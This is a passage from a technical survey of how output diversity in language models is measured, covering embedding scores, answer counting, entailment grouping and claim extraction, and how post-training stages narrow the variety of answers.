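The score is 1 if every answer contradicts every other and −1 if every answer implies every other. The classifier has to run on each pair of answers in both orders, because a detailed answer usually implies a vaguer one but not the reverse, so fifty answers take 2,450 runs.

This measure suits advice and opinions better than fiction. Two love stories with entirely different plots neither imply nor contradict each other, so they score about 0, lower than two answers that disagree about cars. Counting "neither" as a difference would raise the stories' score, but it would also count two answers as different when they make the same main point and add different details.

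### What a mean hides

Very different sets of answers can have the same average similarity. Suppose that two answers typically have a cosine similarity of 0.85 if they share an idea and 0.70 if they don't. A model writes fifty metaphors, of which forty compare time to a river and the other ten each use a different idea. About 64% of the pairs share an idea, so the average is 0.64 × 0.85 + 0.36 × 0.70, or about 0.80. Another model compares time to a river in all fifty answers but varies the wording more, so every pair has a similarity of 0.80. Both sets average about 0.80, although the first contains eleven ideas and the second contains one.

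It would be natural to expect a more sophisticated score to separate the two sets, but in this example none of them does.

| Measure | 40 rivers and 10 unique ideas | 50 loosely worded rivers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 11 | 1 |
| Effective number of ideas | 2.6 | 1 |
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Vendi Score | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Spanning-tree dispersion | 0.18 | 0.20 |

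The Vendi Score, the nearest-neighbour distance and the spanning tree all rate the set with one idea as slightly more varied. They count any difference in embeddings, whether it comes from a new idea or from looser wording. If the similarity were 1 within an idea and 0 between ideas, the Vendi Score would equal the effective number of ideas, which is 1 for this set and 2.6 for the other. So the problem lies mostly in the similarities that go into the formula.

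A histogram of all the pair scores does separate the sets. One has peaks at 0.70 and 0.85, and the other has a single peak at 0.80. Real scores are noisier and the peaks may overlap, so reading some of the answers also helps.

### Testing the scores against people

Tevet and Berant established a way to test diversity scores. They produced sets of answers in which one known factor controlled the variety, then checked how well each score tracked that factor.

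Tevet and Berant first had language models write sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, for three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment, and completing a three-word prompt. Distinct-n correlated more strongly with temperature (rank correlations of 0.76, 0.89 and 0.91) than human ratings of similar sets did (0.69, 0.81 and 0.79). They concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text rather than its content. If so, a score that tracks temperature well may only be measuring variety of wording.

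For the test of content, people wrote the responses. Each worker wrote five answers to the same prompt, making them as different as possible in content and structure. The same worker then chose one of the five and rephrased it five times, keeping the content the same. A good score for variety of meaning should be higher for the five different answers than for the five paraphrases. Each task had 200 sets, half of them different answers and half paraphrases, and the table gives the rank correlation between each score and the kind of set.

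| Score | Story endings | Replies | Three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Cosine distance between sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

These correlations can't reach 1, because there are only two kinds of set and many tied ranks. A score that separated the two kinds perfectly would get 0.87, so the human ratings of story endings separate them almost perfectly. With the best cut-off, they classify 95% of those sets correctly, compared with 90% for the embeddings and 77% for distinct-n.

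Distinct-n still succeeds partly because writers find it hard to change the content of a sentence without changing its words. Tevet and Berant therefore also selected 3,000 sets in which distinct-n had no correlation with the variety of content. On the replies in this harder collection, human ratings still reached 0.70 and the best automatic score 0.60.

In pilot trials, people gave low diversity ratings to sets of responses that were varied but badly written, so the researchers had raters judge the quality of one response before they rated diversity. Raters struggled with sets of more than ten responses. They were also better at rating a whole set than at rating pairs. Averaged pair ratings tracked temperature less well than whole-set ratings did (0.74 against 0.81 for replies), and collecting them cost three times as much.

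The test only compares five different answers with five paraphrases. A language model's answers usually fall between these extremes, with one common idea and a few rare ones, as in the example of the fifty metaphors. The responses were also each one sentence long. The embedding model dates from 2019, so the difference between automatic and human scores may have changed since.

### A benchmark of 21 embedding measures

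*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested how 21 measures respond to three aspects of diversity. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how different the categories are. For metaphors about time, variety would be the number of ideas, balance would be how evenly the metaphors are spread over those ideas, and disparity would be how different the ideas are, such as a river and a thief.

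The measures fall into four families according to what they calculate:

- Distance-based measures, such as the mean pairwise and nearest-neighbour distances, summarise distances directly.
- Geometry-based measures describe the space that the embeddings take up, for example its volume or the spread around its centre.
- Distribution-based measures, such as the Vendi Score, usually compute an entropy or an effective number.
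- Graph-based measures, such as spanning-tree dispersion, connect the items into a network and measure that.

Each test used five collections of 10,000 items that differed in one aspect while the other two stayed fixed. For variety, the number of categories rose from 10 to 50. For balance, the categories went from equal shares to one category holding half of all items. For disparity, the 50 categories came from a growing number of broader groups. The researchers checked whether each measure put the five collections in the right order, using both artificial points and Wikipedia sentences. For the sentences, topics were the categories and subject areas were the broader groups.

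With artificial points, six measures had average rank correlations of at least 0.9 on all three aspects, with little variation between runs. No measure met that standard with Wikipedia sentences. The sentences themselves may partly explain this, since 17.9% of a checked sample had no clear connection to their topic. Graph Entropy had the highest average on these sentences (0.88), followed by one geometry-based measure (0.85), nearest-neighbour distance (0.82) and the Vendi Score (0.77). Disparity was the hardest aspect to measure, and no measure responded to one aspect alone.

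The average correlation for mean pairwise distance was about half what it had been with artificial points, and Su and colleagues advise researchers not to use it. The flattening described above helps explain the result for variety. With ten equal topics, 10% of pairs share a topic, and with fifty topics 2% do. If the distance is 0.6 within a topic and 0.9 between topics, going from ten topics to fifty raises the average only from 0.87 to 0.89, so a little noise can reverse the order of the two scores.

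I would not apply this advice to repeated answers from language models without further tests. The benchmark compares large collections on many topics, whereas a study of models typically has a few dozen answers to one prompt. Mean pairwise distance is also useful in such a study because its expected value doesn't depend on the number of samples and it splits into within-model and between-model parts.

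Graph Entropy, the overall winner, has a weakness that the benchmark was unlikely to expose. For each item, it divides the distances to all other items by their sum, takes the entropy of the resulting shares, and adds up these entropies:

G = −Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ ln fᵢⱼ, where fᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ / Σₖ dᵢₖ

Because of the division, doubling all distances leaves the score unchanged. The fifty loosely worded river answers are all equally far apart, so they get the highest score fifty answers can have. Fifty unrelated answers would get the same score. Graph Entropy measures how even the distances are, so it can't show whether a model's answers are all close together.

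The same group's Python package, *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026), offers 22 measures, with mean pairwise distance, the Vendi Score and Graph Entropy as defaults. The group tried these on 1,000 lines of text, starting with news alone and then adding scientific abstracts, text from the software site GitHub, and YouTube text. The Vendi Score rose at every step, from 90 to 203. Graph Entropy barely changed, going from 6,898.4 to 6,897.5, 6,900.9 and 6,902.2. Its maximum for 1,000 items is 6,906.8, so all four values lie within 0.2% of it. Interpreting a difference between two models on this measure would require a margin of error.

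### How the embedding model affects the scores

The benchmark's results also depended on the embedding model. With the small model MiniLM, mean pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B it was reasonable on both, and with E5, which is similarly large, it was strong on balance but weak on variety. Graph Entropy's correlation for disparity fell from 0.80 with MiniLM to 0.50 with Qwen3. Su and colleagues recommend spanning-tree dispersion for disparity because it was less affected by the choice of model, though they consider no measure reliable for this aspect.

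One reason for such differences is that embeddings don't spread out equally in all directions (anisotropy). In some spaces, nearly all embeddings point roughly the same way, so even unrelated texts have a cosine well above 0. For example, if 60% of the squared length of every embedding comes from a component that all texts share, two texts with nothing else in common have a cosine of 0.6. Fifty such texts would have a Vendi Score of about 9, although they are all unrelated.

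Answers to the same prompt also share a component because they all concern the same topic. This is consistent with the high similarities that Schaeffer and colleagues found even between metaphors that expressed different ideas.

An uneven space may also contain hubs, which are texts that are close neighbours of many others. Hubs make nearest-neighbour distances smaller, even for answers that a reader would find quite different.

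A cosine of 0.8 can therefore mean near-identity in one embedding space and only a shared subject in another, so a fixed threshold doesn't carry over between embedding models. Researchers can calibrate the scale by scoring pairs that people have judged to express the same idea and pairs judged to express different ones. They can also subtract the average embedding from every embedding, which removes the shared component. That average should come from one reference collection for all the language models, because subtracting each model's own average would erase the difference between the models' average answers, which a study of between-model diversity needs.

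The purpose of an embedding model also matters. A style embedding places texts written in a similar way close together, whatever their subject. When Su and colleagues used one in the Wikipedia test, the measures could no longer detect variety of topic. But a style embedding is the right choice for a study of tone or phrasing.

Variety of wording and variety of meaning can differ, as an example in the *emb-diversity* study shows. It compares 826 essays by people with 826 by language models on the same questions. With an ordinary embedding, the mean pairwise distance was almost the same for people (0.825) and models (0.824). With a style embedding, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models, so the models' essays were far more alike in style. Distances from the two embeddings are not on the same scale.

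The near-tie in meaning is less informative than it seems, because each set contains only one essay per question and most of its variety in meaning probably comes from the questions.

Embedding models cut off text beyond a maximum length, so two long stories with similar openings and different endings may score as nearly identical. The *emb-diversity* package can split a long text into parts, embed each part and average the results. The average includes the ending but preserves less of the order of events, so two stories that tell the same events in a different order may still score as similar.

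## Counting distinct answers

A researcher can also sort the answers into classes and count the classes, instead of averaging distances. All answers in a class count as the same, whatever their wording. Fifty loosely worded comparisons of time to a river then form one class, although by embedding score they were as varied as a set with eleven ideas. The researcher can then report the number of classes, the share of answers in the most common class, or the effective number of classes.

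The number of distinct answers depends on when two answers count as the same. Sorting answers into consistent classes requires that if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Comparing exact wording always meets this condition, but judging meaning may not. For example, a reader might match story A with B and B with C, yet find A and C clearly different. The number of classes then depends on the order in which a program sorts the stories.

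### Exact match and the One-Word Census

The simplest rule puts two answers in the same class if they are the same word. Parikh uses this rule in the One-Word Census. The October 2026 version collected eight answers per prompt from 105 models built by more than twenty labs. Ninety-five prompts name a category, such as trees or tools, and one just asks the model to "pick a word". A program puts each reply in lower case, removes punctuation, keeps the last word, and merges plurals and listed variants such as "T-rex" and "tyrannosaurus".

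"Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "Sahara" 99% of those for deserts. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the top answer made up 58%. The lowest share for a top answer was 23%, for "honesty" among virtues. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

Models favour their leading answers more than word frequency would predict. These answers averaged 63% of the total, but would have averaged 12% if the models had drawn from the same sets of answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in ordinary text. "Serendipity" ranks only 113th in frequency among the 122 different words that the models picked. Even models that don't give the leading answer tend to agree on the next choice. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

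Exact match can count two answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "the French capital", as different. It would count nearly every long answer as distinct. For short factual answers, the problem can be small. When *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact match with a rule based on meaning, agreement between answers became slightly worse at predicting mistakes.

Exact match can also make formatting failures look like original answers. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) repeated 31 of the prompts but asked for replies in various data formats. Two models, Granite and MythoMax, produced valid CSV (a table format) only about 1% of the time, and the program counted their malformed replies as unusual answers.

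The format also changed the answers of models that followed it correctly. With JSON, a format that software often requests, the share of "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. When asked repeatedly for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean in ordinary chat but always did in JSON. A count from chat replies may therefore overstate the variety a program would get from the same model.

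### Answer-choice surprisal

The shares above describe the whole group of models. To score a single model, Parikh uses answer-choice surprisal, which measures how unlikely its answers are, judging by the answers of all the other models. The score leaves out the model's own answers because they would make its habits look more common than they are. For an answer a, the formula is

s(a) = −log₂ [(count(a) + 1) / (N + V)]

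Here count(a) is the number of times the other models gave answer a in the category, N is the total number of their answers, and V is the number of different answers in the category, including those of the model being scored. Adding 1 to the count keeps the surprisal finite for an answer that no other model gave. The model's score is the average surprisal of its answers, in bits. Each additional bit means its answers are, on average, half as likely.

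Suppose three other models name a tree eight times each and produce 20 "oaks" and 4 "elms". The model being scored answers "oak" six times and "ash" twice, so V is 3. Each "oak" has a surprisal of −log₂(21/27), or 0.36 bits, and each "ash" has −log₂(1/27), or 4.75 bits. The average is 1.46 bits. A model that always answered "oak" would score 0.31 bits.

In the census, scores ran from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. The second most unusual model, Hermes 4 70B, scored 3.68. Thirty-two percent of Phi-4's answers came from no other model. Parikh checked 22 of these unique answers by hand and found that 15 were valid members of the category. Most of the others were mistakes, such as "barometer" for a type of weather, so errors account for some of Phi-4's apparent originality.

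Ernie 4.5 had looked like an outlier on the embedding score because of its wordiness and formatting, but it got only 1.38 bits in the census and gave no answer unique to it.

Small differences in these scores are mostly noise. The distance between random halves of the same runs is 0.028 bits, which is the noise floor for the group as a whole. The 90% intervals for individual models' surprisal are much wider. GPT-5's interval is 1.28 to 1.67 bits and GPT-6 Astra's is 1.24 to 1.60, so the census can't rank these two. It can separate broad groups, since rankings from random halves of the categories had a median correlation of 0.87.

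Surprisal also mixes between-model and within-model diversity, because a model that varies its answers more will give rare ones more often. Across the 105 models, surprisal and the number of distinct answers per run correlated at 0.85. Parikh therefore also scored only each model's most frequent answer in each category. Mistral Nemo fell from 3.10 to 1.98 bits, so much of its apparent difference from other models came from varied sampling. Claude Fable 5 stayed about the same (1.76 and 1.81 bits) because it repeats its unusual answers, such as gouda for a cheese and mango for a fruit in all eight runs.

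### Comparison with people

Parikh compared the census with the first answers people gave when asked to list members of categories, using norms that Van Overschelde and colleagues published in 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that the two sources share. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. For trees, "oak" made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of people's.

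Countries were the clearest exception. The people were American students, and two thirds of them named the United States, while models named it twice in 820 answers. The other exception, occupations, was nearly a tie.

These figures include repeated answers from each model but only one answer from each person. In 14 categories, Parikh also gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer. The effective number of answers was then 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people, so the gap doesn't depend on counting each model eight times. The two groups had the same most common answer in only 5 of the 14 categories, although 92% of the models' votes were for an answer that at least one person had given.

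The comparison isn't matched, because people listed as many category members as they could, while models gave one word. The students were also a narrow group, and a broader sample would probably have given more varied answers.

### Releases and training stages

Across the census's 58 models from six major providers, later releases had somewhat lower surprisal (a rank correlation of −0.27 with release order). But the mix of small, cheap models and large flagships also differed between older and newer releases. When Parikh compared models only within the same tier, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which chance could easily produce. The census therefore doesn't show that every new generation of models is more conventional.

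The patterns are clearer within individual providers. Surprisal fell across releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen. For GPT, it fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. For Claude, it fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, then rose again to 1.35 for Opus 5.5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5.

Further training of a base model can account for large differences. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same base model, but v3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and v3.2 scored 3.23. Parikh sampled three open model families at each stage of training and scored them against the 105 models to find out when models move towards the common answers.

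| Model family | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

Supervised fine-tuning brought the largest drop in all three families. Part of the drop only reflects models learning to answer, because a base model may continue the text without naming a tree. Parikh avoided this problem by reading the probabilities that each model assigned to the six or so leading answers in each category. The base models already gave the census favourite the highest probability in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and fine-tuning did not raise that share. The base models' favourites were thus already close to the census favourites, and fine-tuning made the models give them more reliably.

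The pattern was different for "serendipity". The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never produced it in 199 attempts to pick a word. The word made up 14% of the answers after supervised fine-tuning, but only 2% after reinforcement learning.

### A classifier trained on human judgments

Exact match can't determine whether two riddles or travel plans are the same in substance. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent.

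The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. They report its accuracy as 79% in the main text but 71% in an appendix. To form classes, a program compares each new answer with one randomly chosen member of every existing class. The answer joins the first class that matches, or starts a new one if none matches.

Errors of this size can narrow the range of scores. If the classifier misjudged 20% of pairs, independently, ten identical answers would form about 2.0 classes on average, and ten different answers would form about 5.5. The real errors are unlikely to be so evenly spread, since some pairs are harder than others and one model in the study averaged 6.74 classes, which is above 5.5. Even so, a score near 2 doesn't establish that a model produces two different answers.

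The classifier also doesn't suit every task. NoveltyBench covers requests without a single correct answer, so *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) needed a separate classifier for solutions to maths problems. That second classifier was 89% accurate on 200 test examples.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has 100 prompts that they wrote and 1,000 taken from real conversations with ChatGPT. They collected ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models released by early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the fewest distinct answers, averaging 1.76 per prompt, while GPT-4o averaged 2.88. Smaller models often gave more distinct answers than larger ones in the same family. In the Gemma 2 family, the average was 5.66 for the smallest model, 3.25 for the middle one and 3.03 for the largest.

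More distinct answers don't necessarily help a user, so the benchmark also has a utility score:

utility = [(1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ)] × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ uᵢ

Here k is the number of answers, uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and the sum includes only answers that start a new class. The patience p, set at 0.8, is the probability that the user asks for another answer. Ten different answers of top quality have a utility of 10, but ten copies of one top-quality answer have a utility of 2.2. Llama-3.2-1B gave the most distinct answers (6.74), but its utility was 2.81, below the 4.63 of the smallest Gemma 2 model.

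For a human comparison, eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they had written, and three models answered each prompt eight times. The people gave more varied answers than any of the models did under ordinary sampling. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, the people named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in each of five sample answers. When the models could see their previous answers and had to give a different one, their answers were about as varied as the people's.

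This again compares one model's repeated answers with single answers from different people. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a person asked repeatedly to recommend a car would probably name the same one each time. The result shows only that eight people give more distinct answers than one model asked eight times.

### Grouping by mutual entailment

Another rule puts two statements in the same class if each implies the other, as "Canberra is Australia's capital" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" do. An entailment classifier checks the implication in both directions. Semantic entropy, which McCabe and colleagues corrected for small samples, is the entropy of classes formed this way.

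The rule's main weakness is that it can treat extra detail as a different answer. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a question about the capital of Australia, where several answers correctly named Canberra but added invented facts about its region or history. The short answer doesn't imply those additions, so the rule split the answers into separate classes, and entropy came out near its maximum although the models nearly all agreed on the capital.

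Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested entailment classifiers on 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length. The classifiers gave the pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. An ordinary embedding model made the opposite error, giving a similarity of 0.91 to answers that contradicted each other on the key fact.

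The rule works better when all the answers are short. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports an audit that found 94% of the grouping correct. Most of the errors split differently worded refusals into separate classes. Wrong merges also occur, and in *Anchor and Check*, 8% of 200 merged pairs clearly did not belong together. One remedy is to extract the short answer before comparing. For essays with many facts, a researcher can instead split the text into single claims, so that an added detail becomes a separate claim.

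### Claims in 27 models and in web search

Wright and colleagues took the second approach. They collected 1.7 million responses from 27 models on 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall, and used Llama 3.1 70B to split the responses into 70 million claims. Testing every pair of claims would have taken too much computation, so they compared each new claim with only the six most similar earlier ones. They added a claim to a class if it and at least one claim already in the class implied each other.

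A claim needs to match only one member to join a class, so a chain of small differences can link claims that don't match directly. Wright and colleagues therefore broke up classes with more than 100 claims. An automatic judge, checked against human ratings, rated the classes 4.17 out of 5 on average for whether their members shared information. It also estimated that 13.8% of the unmatched claims it compared with a class belonged in that class. Grouping by embeddings alone reduced this share to 0.4%, but the rating fell to 3.48 because embeddings also grouped different claims about the same subject.

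The final score is the effective number of claims per topic. GPT-5 had the highest average of any model, 2,621, but the top 40 Google results averaged 3,110, at least 18.7% more. Those pages come from many authors, whereas each model's score comes from one system answering 200 differently worded requests. The gap measures how much variety in claims a reader would lose by replacing the web pages with a single model, but not how varied all 27 models are together.

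Newer models made more varied claims in every family except Qwen. GPT-5's effective number of claims was more than five times GPT-4o's. Giving models passages from web search raised the estimated average from about 940 to about 1,600. Small models made more varied claims than large ones, and Wright and colleagues suggest this may be because large models memorise more. They didn't check whether the claims were true, so invented facts also count as variety. More frequent mistakes could therefore explain part of the small models' greater variety.

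When the researchers scored the same responses by average cosine similarity, the differences by model size and search access disappeared, along with most of the change over time. Counting claims also lets researchers study where the claims come from. For five of eight countries, the models' claims about local people and events reflected English Wikipedia significantly more than Wikipedia in the local language, and the reverse was true for none of the countries.

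### From one word to long answers

A model can make conventional one-word choices and still write long answers with varied content. GPT-5 scored slightly lower than GPT-4o in the census (1.47 bits against 1.63, with overlapping margins), but its long answers contained far more varied claims. The census measures how far a model's choices depart from other models', while the claim count measures the range of one model's content.

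Long answers also combine many choices. Suppose a story requires ten independent choices, and for each one a model picks its favourite option with probability 0.9 and a single alternative with probability 0.1. Two stories match on any one choice 82% of the time, but on all ten only 14% of the time. Counting whole stories would therefore make them look mostly distinct, even though counting each choice separately would show strong favourites. A researcher has to decide which part of the answer to classify, such as the plot of a story or what a metaphor compares time to.

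One-word answers may also exaggerate how much post-training narrows a model. Parikh cites earlier work showing that post-training concentrates probability most at the start of a reply, and a one-word answer is all start. Removing the word limit tests this only in part. Like "oak", the other strong favourites mostly remained dominant, with "rose" falling from 93% to 85% of flowers and "apple" going from 83% to 84% of fruits. But the prompts still asked for a single item, and Parikh scored only the first item chosen in each reply. The test therefore provides little evidence about tone, the structure of an argument, or how a model behaves over a long conversation.

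## Comparing a post-trained model with its base model

It is difficult to compare a model's variety before and after post-training because a base model often continues a request instead of answering it. Its failed answers differ from one another, so they raise its diversity score. For example, in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025), three Llama 3.1 models wrote short programs. The base model looked the most varied by embedding distance, although very few of its programs worked.

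Better prompting reduces the failures, but it also changes how varied the outputs are. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B complete the text "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The completions compared time to many different things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same text, 87% of the completions compared time to a river. Any estimate of how much variety post-training removed therefore depends on how the base model was prompted.

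### An early comparison of two stages

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) instead compared models at two later stages, after SFT and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers supplies the reward. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at temperature 1 and scored how much the answers differed, using wording, embedding distance and contradiction.

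The RLHF models gave much less varied answers to the same prompt than the SFT models. Kirk and colleagues also measured variety across prompts, taking one answer to each of the 500. The RLHF models were less varied on some of these measures too, so their answers to different prompts were somewhat alike. However, they performed better on kinds of input that were not in their training data.

This narrowing happened even though the reward included a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model:

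total reward = r − β × KL

Here r is the second model's rating of an answer, KL measures how far the new distribution of answers is from the SFT model's, and β is the weight of the penalty, which Kirk and colleagues set to 0.05. The distribution with the highest average total multiplies each answer's SFT probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If "oak" and "elm" are equally likely after SFT and "oak" is rated 0.1 higher, "oak" becomes e², or 7.4, times as likely as "elm", which gives it 88% of the answers. A difference of 0.2 gives it 98%. Real training only approximates this result, but a small, consistent preference can outweigh the penalty.

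Karouzos and colleagues cite the study as evidence that post-trained models are more uniform than their base models. But the study's main comparison is with SFT models, and that comparison doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

### Thirteen versions of OLMo 3

Karouzos and colleagues did include the base model. They compared 13 versions of OLMo 3 7B, namely the base model and 12 descendants in three lines:

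- **Think** went through SFT, DPO and RL. Its SFT data were about 2.3 million answers with written-out reasoning, all from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- **Instruct** went through the same three stages, but its SFT data came from more sources and left out the reasoning.
- **RL-Zero** consists of six models that went straight from the base model to RL, with different rewards.

The 15 tasks covered summaries, programming, maths, factual questions, instruction following, stories and contested topics. The table shows the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over all tasks.

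| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct row is easy to misread because Instruct-SFT started from Think-SFT, not from the base model. Think-SFT had kept only 38% of the base model's variety. The second round of SFT raised that to 62%, then DPO lowered it to 39% and RL to 34%. In this case, SFT on broader data made a narrowed model more varied, although the table records a loss relative to the base model.

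The post-trained models lost diversity mainly in meaning. The average embedding distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct, and the Vendi Score of the 16 answers to each prompt fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The wording diversity score (EAD) stayed stable or rose.

For stories, the wording score (EAD) rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher with only the wording score would have reported that post-training made the stories far more varied. Part of the rise may come from base-model stories that repeat their own sentences, since repetition within a text lowers EAD, as repetition across texts does.

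An automatic judge preferred the less varied stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety on this task, but the judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. Its RL stage had not rewarded good stories, so there was little reason for them to change.

RL-Zero's models retained much of the base model's variety, but they were also less accurate on grade-school maths problems. The six models got between 50% and 61% right on a single attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Retention also varied with the kind of reward. Rewards for following instructions left 99% of the base model's variety on average, and rewards for working code left 88%.

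On contested topics, embedding distance fell by 78% in Think, yet its answers contradicted one another more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether Think was expressing several real positions or was simply inconsistent.

### Variety among acceptable answers

Bad answers can decide the ranking. Suppose a base model and the assistant trained from it each reply to "Name a tree" ten times. The base model names oak, elm and ash once each, and its other seven replies are all different and unrelated to the question. The assistant names oak five times, elm twice, and ash, pine and fir once each.

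| Measure | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Different replies in ten draws | 10 | 5 |
| Different trees in ten draws | 3 | 5 |
| Chance that two of the trees named differ | 100% | 76% |

If every reply counts, the base model is twice as varied. If the researcher drops the unrelated text, the assistant is more varied, because it names five different trees and the base model only three. But the assistant also repeats itself more, so the base model is again more varied when the researcher compares only pairs of trees. Three trees are far too few to make that last figure reliable, and a real study would need more replies from the base model.

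A user who reads ten replies is better off with the post-trained model, but a programmer who can discard bad replies automatically might prefer to use the base model and generate more replies.

Shypula and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They wrote 108 programming tasks that describe an input but not what the program should do with it, and sampled 32 programs per task. A program was acceptable if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on every test, so no language model had to judge them.

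Shypula and colleagues compared base, SFT, DPO and RL versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models on effective semantic diversity, which credits a model for programs that both work and differ from one another. Post-trained models scored higher than base models, and preference-tuned models (those with DPO or RL) scored 0.77 standard deviations higher than SFT models. RL accounted for most of that lead, since the difference between DPO and SFT alone could easily have been chance. Preference-tuned models scored higher than SFT models because many more of their programs worked. Among the working programs alone, they produced more duplicates than SFT models did.

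The simple version of one of the study's formulas divides the number of different working programs by the number of draws. The pairwise version, as printed, gives a distance of 1 to a pair with one working and one broken program. Five identical working programs and five broken ones would then score 0.56, although only one distinct program works. Mixed pairs are most common when half the programs fail, so this version favours models that fail about half the time. Giving mixed pairs a distance of 0 would fix this.

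For stories, Shypula and colleagues asked a language model to rate quality and similarity, each from 0 to 1. They multiplied the distance between two stories by both quality ratings. Two completely different stories of quality 0.5 score 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while two stories of quality 0.9 with a distance of 0.4 score 0.32. Preference-tuned models scored higher than SFT models on this product but lower on the unweighted distance. I would always report both measures, because better writing alone can raise the product.

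Karouzos and colleagues measure how much of the loss in variety remains when only correct answers are counted. For example, if the embedding distance falls by 0.20 over all answers and by 0.10 over correct ones, half of the loss comes from correct answers becoming more alike and half from removing mistakes. The share from correct answers becoming more alike was 38% on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, and 57% to 64% on the maths tasks. These shares fall between the extremes, which were HumanEval and instruction following, so no single correction would suit every task.

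The base model got about 8.5 of 16 answers right on the grade-school maths problems, and its correct answers had a Vendi Score of 1.7. The post-trained models, Think and Instruct, had Vendi Scores of 1.3 to 1.6 on most of the tasks with checkable answers. The real gap is probably wider, because the post-trained models had more correct answers and the Vendi Score tends to rise with the number of answers.

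Variety among correct answers is useful when a program draws several answers and takes the most common one. On a set of algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and it gained 15% from taking the most common answer, compared with 7% for the Think model.

### Where the narrowing begins

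Researchers disagree about which part of training causes the narrowing. Fortier and colleagues argue that it begins in the base model and that SFT only reveals and strengthens existing preferences. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) attributes it to DPO rather than SFT. Karouzos and colleagues tie it to the training data. The three studies compared different models and measured different things.

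| Study | Comparison | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fortier and colleagues | SFT, DPO and RL versions of two OLMo 3 and two Tülu 3 models, plus separate tests of base models | Cosine similarity of 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, and the share of the favourite image in metaphors |
| Liu | Base, SFT and DPO versions of Mistral 7B, with a repeat on Tülu 3 | Share of 200 factual questions on which all ten answers fall into one class |
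| Karouzos and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B base model and 12 descendants | Embedding distance of 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks |

Liu's evidence for DPO is the weakest of the three. Of 200 questions, the number with a single class of answers was 0 for the Mistral base model, 3 (1.5%) after SFT and 8 (4.0%) after DPO. The average number of classes per question fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and to 8.01 after DPO, so by that measure the two stages contributed about equally. For Tülu 3, the average fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after SFT, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and RL.

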